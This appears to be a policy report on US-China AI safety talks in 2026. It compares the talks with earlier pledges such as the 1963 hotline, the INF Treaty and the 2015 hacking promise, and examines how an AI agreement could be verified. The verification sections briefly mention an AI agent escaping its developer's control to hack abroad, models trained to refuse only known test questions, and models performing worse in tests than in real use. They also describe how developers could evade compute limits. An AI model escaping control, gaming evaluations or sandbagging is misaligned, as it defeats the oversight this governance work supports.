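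On 8 September, Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. In principle, an agreement that each side could check would solve that problem. But in April he had told The Wall Street Journal, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over". Someone who believes this would be reluctant to accept equal limits even if China were certain to obey them. Trump's position in September was closer to Bessent's April remark. He said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a November report on ChinaTechNews.com.

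Trump has not blocked talks, and officials can do useful work on a communication channel or an exchange about testing without his enthusiasm. They are much less likely to secure limits on American companies without it, because he would have to defend those limits against the companies and members of his own party.

Sceptics also doubt that the two governments mean the same thing by safety. Kevin Allison of the Center for European Policy Analysis, another Washington think tank, thinks Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Communist Party. Just before the September summit, he predicted "at best, a working group, hotline, or framework for future talks", which is very close to what the two governments announced. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University expected little beyond a statement of principles. The incident channel went somewhat further than that, at least on paper. Jiang thought real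 progress "might also need some accident or crisis".

In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, Dylan Welch accepts the low expectations but argues that the two leaders should build channels now because they will need them when the dangers become harder to ignore. If Jiang is right that only a crisis would move the governments, Welch's advice is sensible, since officials who already know each other could act faster.

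Other sceptics think the talks could do harm. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor in May that he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner" and thought a dialogue would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the talks. He said the United States and China were the two innovators in AI and needed to discuss its "parameters" so that there could be "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details. The disagreement did not follow party lines, which could matter if a president asked the Senate to approve a treaty.

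Blumenthal had reason to worry about theft. On 8 September the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American models. American officials also allege that China sends spies to unofficial talks on AI. But the laboratories allegedly took the data from the models themselves, which did not require an official dialogue. Official talks would add to the danger only if American officials revealed something Chinese companies could not already get, which Singer's limits are meant to prevent.

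The talks might also give China more time. McGuire thinks Beijing sees Washington's wish to talk as a chance to win concessions and close the gap in AI, according to Domino Theory. Kimmel describes a similar argument among China hawks, who say that long negotiations usually suit Beijing because they delay changes to the status quo. The evidence is mixed. Washington tightened its chip controls in November while the dialogue was under way, so the talks had not stopped it from acting. But a year earlier it had paused sanctions over the Salt Typhoon hacking campaign to protect a trade deal, and it might hold back again to protect a deal on AI.

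McGuire does not oppose dialogue between the two governments, but he wants it to cover only AI safety and leave out export controls. Kimmel thinks the hawks make fair points but have not shown that cooperation is hopeless, since disputes over chips can stay in the economic talks.

Blumenthal would prefer that leaders not instruct their officials to pursue cooperation. Kreps and Allison expect officials to produce a text, but not one that limits what either country most wants to build. Sceptics who stress China's record would expect it not to comply even with a binding agreement.

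### Two questions of fact

Part of this disagreement is about values, such as how much danger is worth accepting to stay ahead of a rival. But much of it depends on two questions that evidence can help answer.

One question is whether promises between American and Chinese leaders have lasted. Xi and Barack Obama made one about commercial hacking in 2015, and Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis says that if it ever had any force, that is "pretty much gone now". If most such promises lapse when relations worsen or a president leaves office, Trump's and Xi's attention is a poor basis for anything that has to work for years. Negotiators could choose AI issues on which an agreement would serve both countries, if some earlier promises have survived for that reason.

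The other is whether either country could check that the other was keeping a promise about AI. Wagman's enforceable brakes and McGuire's constraints both depend on such checks. If they are possible without exposing military or commercial secrets, the two leaders could accept limits that neither would accept on trust. If not, a binding agreement might restrain only the more honest government. The technical exchanges that Singer and Sheehan recommend may then be the most that leaders can safely authorise.

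## What earlier leaders' pledges led to

Some promises between American presidents and their Soviet or Chinese counterparts have lasted for decades, and others have broken down within a few years. The hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1963 was still in place after the Soviet Union collapsed, and a treaty signed in 1987 rid both countries of a whole class of nuclear missiles. China's 2015 promise not to hack American companies for their trade secrets had at most a partial and temporary effect. Most of the lasting promises were easy to keep. The missile treaty required much more of both countries, and inspectors checked that they complied.

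### The 1963 hotline

The Cuban missile crisis led Washington and Moscow to set up a direct line between their leaders, but the idea was older. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) says that Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, suggested it to American officials in 1958. By the summer of 1962 both governments had included a version of it in their disarmament proposals, but the talks stalled. During the crisis that October, President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to bargain through ordinary diplomatic channels, and *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) recounts that some messages took many hours to arrive. Washington proposed the line again two months later. Moscow accepted in April 1963, the two governments signed an agreement in June, and the line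 opened on 30 August.

Fear explains much of this speed, but the Americans had also made the offer easier to accept. Earlier in 1962 the Soviet Union had treated better communications as an inseparable part of a plan for general disarmament, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists. In December the Americans said that governments could adopt such measures one at a time, so the two sides could agree on a link without settling anything else, much as the AI channel did not have to wait for a deal on chips.

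The agreement was a short memorandum with a technical annex. In the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963, reproduced by FAS), each government promised to keep the link running continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its own leader. The annex covered telegraph machines, encoding equipment and a year's supply of spare parts. The State Department published the agreement in its official series of treaties and other international acts as *Direct communications link, memorandum of understanding* (1963), so Washington evidently regarded it as more than a political promise.

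Neither government promised to send a message. In their proposal, the Americans had argued that there was no need to list in advance every situation in which the leaders might use the link. That precedent is somewhat reassuring, because Washington and Beijing have not defined a serious AI incident. But officials might disagree about whether a runaway AI agent was worth reporting, whereas a president would recognise a nuclear crisis without a definition.

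The link carried text because its designers feared that a telephone would encourage hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and bad translations, according to Simon and Simon. The leaders first used it for something substantial on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin wrote to President Lyndon Johnson, and the two sides exchanged 20 messages in six days, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the war.

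One exchange closely resembles what an AI alert might do. On 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were on their way only to investigate. It was the only exchange the Americans began. FAS credits the hotline with preventing a misunderstanding about American fleet movements.

Two days later, Kosygin used the same line to warn of "a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe" unless Israel stopped fighting. Johnson responded by moving the fleet closer to Syria. Miller concludes that a hotline can calm a crisis or inflame it, depending on what the leaders write. Simon and Simon also note that the two governments did not use the line during the three weeks before the war, when they might have prevented it. They consider it a poor channel for negotiation because the leaders' messages travelled faster than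 the information their diplomats were gathering.

The hotline therefore did what its founders had promised. Neither government had to give up any weapons for it, and both could easily tell whether it worked by whether messages arrived. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists the hotline memorandum as still in force in January 2020.

### A duty to report nuclear accidents

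In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union added a duty to report certain dangers, which makes that year's agreement a better model for an AI incident channel than the hotline itself. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971) required each country to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also had to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or if something seemed to be interfering with those systems. Both had to give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond their territory towards the other country. For urgent messages, they would mainly use the hotline.

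The agreement came into force on signature and has no end date. Two special working groups had prepared both the agreement and an upgrade to the hotline alongside the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the main negotiations on nuclear missiles. Those larger talks produced their own agreements eight months later, in May 1972. The leaders used the hotline again during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, but the satellite circuits that the two governments had agreed in 1971 to add did not begin working until January 1978.

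Even this agreement left each government considerable discretion. In less serious unexplained incidents, each country "may" inform the other or ask for information, but neither promised to reply. Each also agreed to maintain and improve its own safeguards "as it deems necessary". This commitment resembles Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel", although the Soviet and American governments also obliged themselves to warn each other.

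The agreement provided for consultations but no inspections or penalties. A country with radar and satellites could see many missile launches and check whether it had been notified of them, but it was much less likely to discover an accident inside a closed Soviet or American base. AI incidents would be similar in that a victim in the other country may notice a break-in, but outsiders may never learn about a dangerous failure inside a company's laboratory.

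### From "must never be fought" to a treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985. Their joint statement (Reagan Library, 1985) was a political commitment and included the sentence "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The officials Rozanne Ridgway and Aleksandr Bessmertnykh negotiated it overnight, finishing at about six in the morning, according to another U.S. Department of State *Editorial Note*.

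Like the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, the sentence from the 1985 Geneva summit did not require either government to do anything new. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty two years later, but formal talks on the missiles had begun in 1981, according to the U.S. Department of State's *INF Treaty* (1987). The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, and the Americans deployed new missiles in Western Europe as planned. The talks resumed in March 1985, eight months before the summit, so this history does not support the conclusion that the sentence led to the treaty.

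The leaders contributed more through other parts of the statement, which called for early progress on an interim agreement about these missiles and said negotiators would include effective ways to check compliance. When they met again in Reykjavik in October 1986, the Soviet side agreed in principle to inspections on its territory. The American missiles already in Europe also gave Moscow a strong reason to bargain. Reagan and Gorbachev thus helped a negotiation in which the two sides already had delegations, drafts and something to trade.

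The Geneva statement had a more direct result. Reagan and Gorbachev had asked experts to study centres for reducing nuclear risk, and less than two years later their governments signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987). Its preamble repeats that a nuclear war must never be fought. The two leaders also said in Geneva that they would not seek military superiority, but they did not assign separate negotiators to that promise or set up a way to check it. It is hard to name a weapon that either country gave up because of it.

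The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Senate gave its consent in May 1988 and the treaty took effect on 1 June. By mid-1991, less than six years after the Geneva statement, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

Inspectors confirmed each country's initial list of missiles and watched the missiles' destruction. They could make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Up to 30 inspectors could stay permanently at a missile factory in the other country, according to International Information Programs, a former State Department office. A joint commission dealt with disputes and technical questions and met 26 times in 13 years.

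The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a forbidden cruise missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Russia denied it. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that the commission met in November 2016 but made no progress. The United States withdrew in 2019. The end of inspections may have made cheating easier. But relations between Washington and Moscow had become much worse by 2014, so Russia might have abandoned the treaty even if inspections had continued.

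The INF Treaty is the best precedent for leaders accepting a limit that required a large sacrifice, but the missiles it covered are less like AI than anything the other pledges covered. Inspectors could count missiles at declared sites and watch workers destroy them, while a company can copy an AI model as easily as any other computer file.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

Barack Obama and Xi's 2015 promise is a much closer comparison. It involved the same two countries, private companies and software, and conduct that a government can easily deny. On 16 September, shortly before Xi's state visit, Obama called the alleged Chinese theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. The press was also reporting that his administration was preparing sanctions.

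On 25 September the White House announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise was political and did not cover ordinary spying for national security. The two governments also agreed that ministers would meet twice a year to review how well each side answered requests for help with hacking cases, and that a hotline would handle disputes about those requests. Standing beside Xi, Obama asked, "are words followed by actions?", according to the Reuters report *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*, published in Lincoln Daily News.

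At first China seemed to be keeping its word. Security executives and government advisers thought so in June 2016, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). The main evidence came from FireEye, an American security company, which studied 72 groups it believed to be based in China or working for Chinese interests. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) counted 262 successful intrusions since early 2013, 182 of them into the networks of American organisations. The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*.

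Most of that fall came too early for the promise to have caused it. FireEye found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the summit. It also saw a drop just before Xi's visit, possibly because Chinese officials wanted to avoid embarrassment. FireEye attributed the longer decline to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hackers and American pressure, including criminal charges against five Chinese military officers in May 2014. John Carlin, who had overseen such cases at the Justice Department, emphasised those charges when explaining the decline, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*.

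FireEye's count also included only the intrusions it found, mostly through its own customers and investigations, so the count could have fallen because hackers had become stealthier. After the promise, FireEye still saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. In several cases it saw no theft, and in others the hackers wanted technology with both commercial and military uses. An intrusion alone did not prove that China had broken its promise, because the promise depended on why the hackers wanted the data.

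In December 2018, a little over three years after the summit, the United States formally accused China of breaking the promise. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* states that the hacking in a new criminal case "violates the commitment" of 2015. The charges were not a verdict, but they show that the US government no longer believed China was complying. Trump's first administration had already replaced the ministers' meetings in 2017 with a broader dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met that October and is not known to have met again.

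Xi's promise probably helped keep hacking down for a year or two, especially because Obama had threatened sanctions if it continued. Intrusions did fall, so the episode does not show that Xi's word was worthless. But an AI agreement with the same weaknesses would leave the two governments arguing over what somebody had done and why, with a private company's partial data as the main evidence.

### Calls that Beijing did not take

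American officials considered offering China a hotline in 1971, when one of them thought the Chinese "could easily accept this proposal", according to Miller. The two governments did not agree on one until 1998. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane, with a crew of 24, made an emergency landing at a Chinese airfield. American officials phoned their Chinese counterparts for hours without getting an answer. China held the crew for eleven days, and the presidential hotline does not appear to have helped.

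The two defence ministries set up their own phone line in 2008, and the 2015 summit produced new rules on military crisis communications. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. Beijing refused, and its defence ministry later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

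In 2001 Chinese officials may have been afraid to say anything before their leaders had decided what to say, but that does not explain why Beijing turned down the request to talk in 2023. Refusing to talk is an easy way to show anger, and the other side usually cannot do anything about it. The problem in both crises was political, so better equipment would not have solved it. An AI channel could fail in the same way if a serious incident angered the Chinese leadership, which is when Washington would most need it.

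Lines that people use every day seem to work better. During the war in Syria, American and Russian air controllers sometimes used a line ten or twelve times a day to keep their aircraft apart, according to press reports cited by Miller. China and India agreed on a hotline in 2010 but were still disputing the details in 2018. American and Chinese officials might be more likely to answer an AI alert if they already used the channel for routine technical questions.

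### The promises made at Woodside

When Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to talk about AI, they also made two promises whose results are easier to trace. China would cooperate against the trade in chemicals for making fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year, and the two armed forces would resume high-level contacts. These were largely promises to restore cooperation that China had cut off in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives.

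The military contacts resumed quickly. The two countries' top officers spoke by video in December 2023, and their defence ministers met in Singapore the following May. But in November 2024 the Chinese minister declined to meet Austin in Laos, after an American arms sale to Taiwan. In September 2026 the two governments were still promising faster work on military crisis communications.

Officials formed a working group on fentanyl in January 2024, and China began controlling three more of the chemicals that September. American overdose deaths fell by about a quarter in 2024. As with the hacking figures, the fall had begun before the leaders met, so it is weak evidence that their promise worked. Trump considered China's efforts inadequate and imposed tariffs on Chinese goods over fentanyl in early 2025. He halved them after the Busan meeting that October, when China agreed to restrict more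 chemicals.

This case resembles AI regulation in that private companies make the dangerous product, and each government has to make its own companies follow the rules. Washington can read a Chinese regulation on chemicals as soon as Beijing publishes it, but finding out how strictly Chinese officials enforce it is much harder.

### The cases side by side

| Promise | Legal form | What followed within about five years | Way to check | Likeness to AI talks |
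|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Memorandum in force on signature | Line opened in ten weeks; leaders used it in 1967 | Messages arrive or they do not | Close to the incident channel |
| Nuclear accidents, 1971 | Agreement in force on signature | Leaders used the hotline in 1973; planned satellite link not yet working | Launches often visible; hidden accidents not | Closest to a duty to report |
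| No nuclear war, 1985 | Political statement | Risk reduction centres and INF Treaty in 1987 | None for the sentence itself | Close to the Lima sentence |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Treaty with Senate consent | Both sides destroyed their missiles by 1991 | Inspectors and exchanges of data | Limited, because missiles are easy to count |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Political commitment | Fewer intrusions, then an American accusation in 2018 | Company data and criminal investigations | Close |
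| US-China hotline, 1998 | Working arrangement between governments | American calls unanswered in the 2001 crisis | Somebody takes the call or does not | Close to the incident channel |
| Fentanyl chemicals, 2023 | Political commitment | New controls in 2024; American tariffs in 2025 | Published rules, seizures of drugs | Moderate |
| Military contacts, 2023 | Political commitment | Resumed in weeks; partly interrupted in 2024 | Meetings take place or do not | Close to the dialogue |

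The eight cases can help test explanations of why some promises last, but they cannot show how likely an AI agreement is to last. People remember these cases because they were great successes or notorious failures. A fair sample would also include forgotten promises, such as the 2015 White House fact sheet's goal of having a million American students learning Mandarin by 2020. The cases are also not independent, since the Soviet and American negotiators of 1971 and 1987 built on their predecessors' work. And only three years have passed since the promises of 2023.

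### What made promises last

Shared alarm helped to start the hotline, but alarm alone is not enough. The 2001 collision also alarmed Washington and Beijing, yet their defence ministries did not get a direct line for another seven years. In 2015 the alarm was mostly American, and China acted under threat of sanctions. This matters for AI because the evidence of alarm over Mythos is much stronger in Washington than in Beijing.

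The lasting US-Soviet agreements gave officials a way to keep working on them after they were signed. The hotline had technical agencies, the accidents agreement provided for consultations, and the INF Treaty had its commission. But the 2015 promise also had regular ministerial meetings at first, and the INF commission could not settle the dispute about Russia's missile. Such arrangements can solve practical problems when both governments want the agreement to continue, but they cannot make either government want it to.

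Promises needed checking when a country could gain by breaking them. Neither Washington nor Moscow gained anything by secretly disabling the hotline, so nobody had to inspect it. Each could have gained by hiding missiles, so both let foreign inspectors into their factories. Under the 2015 promise, China was supposed to give up something valuable, but the Americans had no reliable way to check whether it had, and within about three years they were accusing China of cheating.

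A government that breaks a pledge also has to face consequences. Under the INF Treaty, a country that rebuilt its missiles could expect the other to do the same. On hacking and fentanyl, the United States used criminal charges, sanctions or tariffs, which may have influenced Beijing more than the promises themselves. China faced no comparable consequences for refusing Austin's call.

Events in 1963 give some support to the hopeful view of AI diplomacy. Kennedy (1963) called the hotline "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped for broader measures. That August, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But the Cuban crisis could have led to both agreements, so the sequence of events does not prove that the hotline made the treaty possible. Sceptics can point to the calls that Beijing did not take and to the 2015 promise,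 which involved the United States and China and a technology more like AI than missiles are.

The modest view fits most cases best. Governments usually kept promises to communicate or take precautions when doing so served their own interests, although Beijing has stopped communicating when angry. Based on that record, the AI dialogue and incident channel have a reasonable chance of surviving. A limit on the most capable models would be more like the INF Treaty, and the two governments have not yet publicly discussed how they would verify compliance or how they would respond if the other broke it.

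## What a binding AI agreement would have to cover and how it could be checked

A binding agreement between the United States and China to send alerts about AI incidents would need no Senate vote and little checking. A limit on training the largest models would be much harder to check, because satellites can find the data centres such training needs but cannot show what the chips inside are doing. Outsiders would find it even harder to tell whether a government was keeping a promise about military decisions.

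### The legal forms

A promise to another government can take three forms in American law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023):

- Political commitment: it creates no legal duty, though breaking it can have a political cost.
- Executive agreement: it binds the United States under international law but does not need the Senate's consent as a treaty does. The president makes it under an existing treaty, an act of Congress or the president's own constitutional powers.
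- Treaty: it is also binding, and two thirds of the Senate must consent. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block it.

The dialogue and the incident channel agreed in September 2026 appear to be political commitments. As quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, the two governments' texts create no legal duty and are almost identical, except that one calls the technology SI and the other AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) states that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Bessent's November statement on military decisions is weaker still, since China has not confirmed it and, as Udinmwen notes, neither side has explained how it would work.

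Officials could make the channel binding fairly easily. The 1963 hotline memorandum and the 1971 nuclear accidents agreement both took effect on signature, and an executive agreement on AI alerts could too.

Since 2022 the State Department has had to send Congress the text of any political commitment likely to affect foreign policy significantly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The chair or the senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee can also request a text in writing, as a senator did in 2025 over an arrangement with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States. But the law exempts commitments made under the authority of the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, and it may not require officials to write down a spoken commitment, so it might not cover whatever Trump and Xi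 said about military decisions.

A binding limit on weapons would need more support at home. Federal law, as published in Counsel Stack's *22 U.S.C. § 2573*, requires a treaty or new legislation for agreements that would limit American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". Ordinary legislation avoids the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs, and Congress used it in 1972 to approve an interim agreement on Soviet and American missiles. It is unclear whether the requirement would apply to a limit on training commercial AI models, which are not obviously armaments.

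Even a treaty might not bind American AI companies by itself. Many treaties bind the United States but have no effect in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. In China, the standing committee of the national legislature ratifies important treaties, and it is very unlikely to refuse one that Xi wants.

### What each government means by AI safety

The two governments have not published a shared definition of AI safety. Before the September summit, Asia Times reported that the American agenda would be managing the risks of the most advanced models and protecting intellectual property. Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and they expected Washington to tighten its technology controls further.

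The table compares five things that either government may mean by AI safety.

| Meaning | United States | China | Could both sign it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by non-state actors | Bessent's stated aim in May | In its 2023 initiative; Xi repeated it in September | Yes, if the text names particular harms |
| Loss of human control | Testing before release; human oversight | "Always under human control", not defined | Perhaps, for accidents that cross the border |
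| Military use | Bessent: humans in major decisions | Confirmed only for nuclear weapons | So far, only the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Political stability | Not part of the talks | Control over what chatbots say | No |
| Access to technology | Keep advanced chips and models from China | End American restrictions | No, because the aims conflict |

Within the overlap, a text could precisely describe two dangers: a terrorist group using AI to make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, and an AI agent escaping its developer's control and breaking into computers in the other country. Specialists interviewed in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) also saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management. A general ban on hacking with AI would not work, because both governments hack.

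Negotiators could also list specific harms instead of using the word "safety". The Chinese term, *anquan*, also means security, so a treaty on "AI safety" might oblige the Americans to prevent accidents while letting Beijing claim that it covered political criticism too. A list would leave less room for that claim.

### Alerts about incidents

Suppose each government promised to warn the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI agent developed in its own country had broken into computers in the other country. A government would break the promise if it learned of such a case and said nothing, or waited until the victim complained.

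The victim would often notice the break-in but would not know when the other government had found out. Australia's long wait to hear about the Medicare breach, for example, does not show when officials in Washington learned of it. A binding agreement would therefore have to require companies to report such cases to their own government and keep the agent's logs, so that the two sides could compare dates.

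Employees might be the only witnesses to a failure that stayed inside a laboratory, so the promise would depend partly on laws that protect whistleblowers.

Still, neither country would gain much by cheating. A government that hid an incident would avoid some embarrassment, but the other side might mistake the accident for an attack. The promise to send alerts is therefore the easiest of these promises to make binding, even though a government could sometimes break it in secret.

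### Humans in major military decisions

A government would break this promise if it let a machine start a major operation without a person's approval. Another country could see the missiles or drones but not whether a person or a machine had ordered the attack. If the government said that an officer had approved it, other countries usually couldn't disprove that without a defector, an intercepted message or records from the weapon itself.

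Inspectors would not solve this problem. To confirm that a weapon always waited for approval, they would have to study its software, which would also show them how to defeat it. After they left, an update could remove the approval step. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates the possibility of verifying rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and predicts that it would be only "limited" after five years of serious effort.

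A vague promise would be even harder to check, so a useful text would have to define a major operation and specify how much time and information the person approving it needs. The two governments could at least exchange their written rules on who must approve what. Those rules would not prove what happened in a war, but both governments have reason to follow them, since no leader wants a machine to start a war by mistake.

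### No AI help with biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids the United States and China from developing biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. An AI agreement could also require each government to stop its companies from releasing models that help other people make these weapons. One example would be a model that guides someone with little training through making a virus more dangerous.

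Outsiders can test a public model by asking it for such help. American officials could download many of the best Chinese models and test them thoroughly, including with their safeguards removed. Chinese officials could test closed American models only through the companies' own services, so the rule would be easier to check for Chinese models than for American ones.

The governments would also have to agree on how much help is too much, since textbooks contain some of the same information. Developers who knew the test questions could train their models to refuse only those, so Harack and colleagues recommend keeping parts of such tests secret. A model might also perform worse in a test than in real use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that examining public products would miss violations involving unreleased models. A secret government programme to design weapons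 with AI could go unnoticed, just as a secret biological weapons programme without AI could.

The rule would still help against terrorists and criminals. It would be much less useful if either government suspected the other of preparing for biological war.

### Limits on training the largest models

Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. A government can limit that number, so researchers often base proposed treaties on it. Biden's 2023 executive order, since repealed, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations to the government.

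A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second spends much of its time waiting for data. At 40% use, it does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Completing 10²⁶ operations in that time would take about 32,000 chips. If each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the data centre draws about 45 megawatts, as much as roughly 37,000 average American homes.

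It is hard to build something that size without anyone noticing. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 chips of the kind in this example (Nvidia's H100). The main clue is the cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres but needs an array of cooling towers, which are rare on small buildings. In one test, software analysing satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. However, the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, and spy agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

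Investigators can also follow many chips from the factory, because only a few companies make the memory, packaging and machinery that advanced AI chips require. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. But China makes a growing share of its own chips, and other countries could not track all of those without access to Chinese factories.

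Outsiders can't check a promise about military decisions the way they can check one about data centers, because an officer's approval requires no visible equipment such as cooling towers. This is a good reason to treat the two promises differently, even if both governments sincerely intend to keep them.

Finding a data centre does not prove that its owner has broken a limit, because the chips could be running a model to answer questions from millions of users instead of training one. Somebody would have to inspect the data centre from the inside to tell which.

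### Why the limit becomes harder to check

A strict limit is harder to check than a loose one, because it can forbid even small training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which limited the size of a training run, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows the same calculation for that range.

| Size of training run | Chips for 90 days | Power | Above 10 megawatts? |
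|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 megawatts | No |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | No |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | Yes |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 megawatts | Yes |

A satellite would probably miss a training run just above either of the two lowest ceilings. A developer evading the limit could also use fewer chips for longer. Over a year instead of 90 days, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts, close to the power level at which satellites begin to miss data centres.

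Better methods reduce the computing needed for the same result. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. On that trend, a model that needs 45 megawatts today would need 15 next year and 5 the year after. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. A sudden advance could be worse because it might come without warning. According to the same estimate, the design behind today's language models alone brought as much improvement as about two years of ordinary progress.

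Developers can also spread training over several sites. Ten sites with 3,200 chips each would use 4.5 megawatts apiece, and none would stand out. Slow connections between the sites make training less efficient, but Harack and colleagues assumed that these losses would become small, so that their proposals would still work if that happened.

A third weakness is that developers increasingly improve models after the main training run, by training them further on particular tasks or letting them reason longer about each question. A limit that counts only the first run misses both. Scher and colleagues propose a separate ceiling for later training, but they acknowledge that once a model can cause a catastrophe in ordinary use, governments must also control how people run it, which they warned in late 2025 would need more invasive measures. Mythos came out about five months later, and officials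 were alarmed by the hacking that the finished model could do.

### Looking inside a data centre

Inspectors could visit data centres with current technology, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but inspections need many people and cannot provide continuous monitoring. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often make up for technology that does not exist yet.

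The difficulty is checking the computing without revealing it. Harack and colleagues, who wrote for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, suggest a system that would work roughly as follows:

1. Inspectors from both countries examine the equipment in a data centre and then monitor it, so that nobody can secretly change it.
2. The chips, or devices attached to the network cables, produce a short code for the data they handle. The code does not reveal the data, but it will no longer match if somebody alters them.
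3. The company later sends the real data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that the two countries have built and guard together.
4. Programs there confirm that the data match the codes and check whether the company followed the rules. The inspectors see only the result.

An American company could thus show Chinese inspectors that it had stayed within a training limit without giving them its model. Some leading AI chips already have features that could produce the codes. The researchers thought that network devices might take only months of focused work, whereas new features inside chips would take years to develop and spread. Inspectors cannot fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a rival could suspect that the new features hid something else.

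*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the network approach. It proposes recording the data that enter and leave a group of chips, without requiring the two sides to trust the same processor. The recordings would be evidence of what the chips had done. Other methods would still have to establish whether that work was allowed and whether a country had undeclared chips elsewhere.

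The Oxford study concluded that nobody could verify rules on data centre computing in 2025, but that five years of serious engineering effort would make it possible if the political will existed. The United States and China have not announced a joint programme to develop the necessary technology, so the five years have probably not begun.

### Secrecy and hidden chips

Governments may refuse inspections even if the monitoring equipment works, because a data centre may hold a company's most valuable model, private customer data or military plans. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a method good enough for road traffic figures might be unacceptable for state secrets. Each side would also worry that the equipment was being used to spy on it.

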